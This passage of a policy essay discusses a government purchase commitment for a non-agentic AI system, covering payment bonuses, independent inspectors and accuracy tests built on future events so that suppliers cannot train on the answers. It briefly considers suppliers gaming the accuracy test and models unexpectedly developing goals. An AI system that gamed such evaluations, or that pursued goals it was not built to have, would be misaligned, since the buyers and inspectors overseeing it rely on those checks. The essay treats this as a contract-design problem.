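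The payment terms would also affect what the supplier works on. Under a single pass mark, a supplier that reaches a Brier score of 0.07 gains nothing by improving to 0.06, so it will focus on lowering its costs. A bonus for each improvement would keep it working on accuracy. But accuracy is also the easiest requirement for an ordinary reasoning model to meet, and a large bonus would tempt the supplier to cut corners on training, which is much harder for inspectors to check. The commitment should therefore make any payment conditional on meeting the training clause.

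### Who decides, and whether the promise holds

A government that judges the test itself can fail a product it no longer wants to pay for, and the supplier knows this. The vaccine commitment instead relied on an independent committee and the World Health Organization's quality checks. Nothing equivalent exists for non-agentic AI, and many of the people able to interpret the training records would be LawZero's staff, collaborators or competitors. The governments could have statisticians with no stake in the design run the accuracy test, and a separate group, chosen before any supplier applies, inspect the training.

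The accuracy test could use questions whose answers nobody knows yet, such as which suspected drug reactions regulators will confirm over the next six months, so a supplier couldn't train on the answers. The governments would wait six months for a result, which is still far quicker than Blacker's five-year evaluation.

The product may be out of date by the time it passes. A vaccine that works in 2026 will usually still be worth having in 2030, but an AI system that beats a pass mark set in 2026 may be far worse than the agents on sale by then. The governments could require it to come within, say, 10% of the best available system's Brier score. That would protect the agencies but lower the supplier's chance of passing, and if that chance fell to 25%, the price would almost double. It would be simpler to split the promise into two rounds, with a fresh test and new money for a second version.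 This would also avoid the problem that buyers of secure computers ran into.

Changes of government are harder to plan for. A new minister can drop a commitment that a predecessor announced in a speech. In the example, raising the supplier's confidence in payment from 60% to 90% cuts the total promise by $133 million, so credibility is worth paying for. The vaccine donors signed binding agreements, and the World Bank backed the payments. Governments could do the same here, or put the money in a fund that neither government can empty alone.

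But a promise that no later government can break would also bind those governments to a product that turned out to be dangerous. If researchers found in 2029 that models trained this way develop goals after all, the agencies would need to be able to end the contract. The contract could allow that only when the independent inspectors, not ministers, conclude that the training no longer supports the safety claim. The supplier would then reasonably bear the risk that its science is wrong, but not the risk that a newly elected government cancels the contract.
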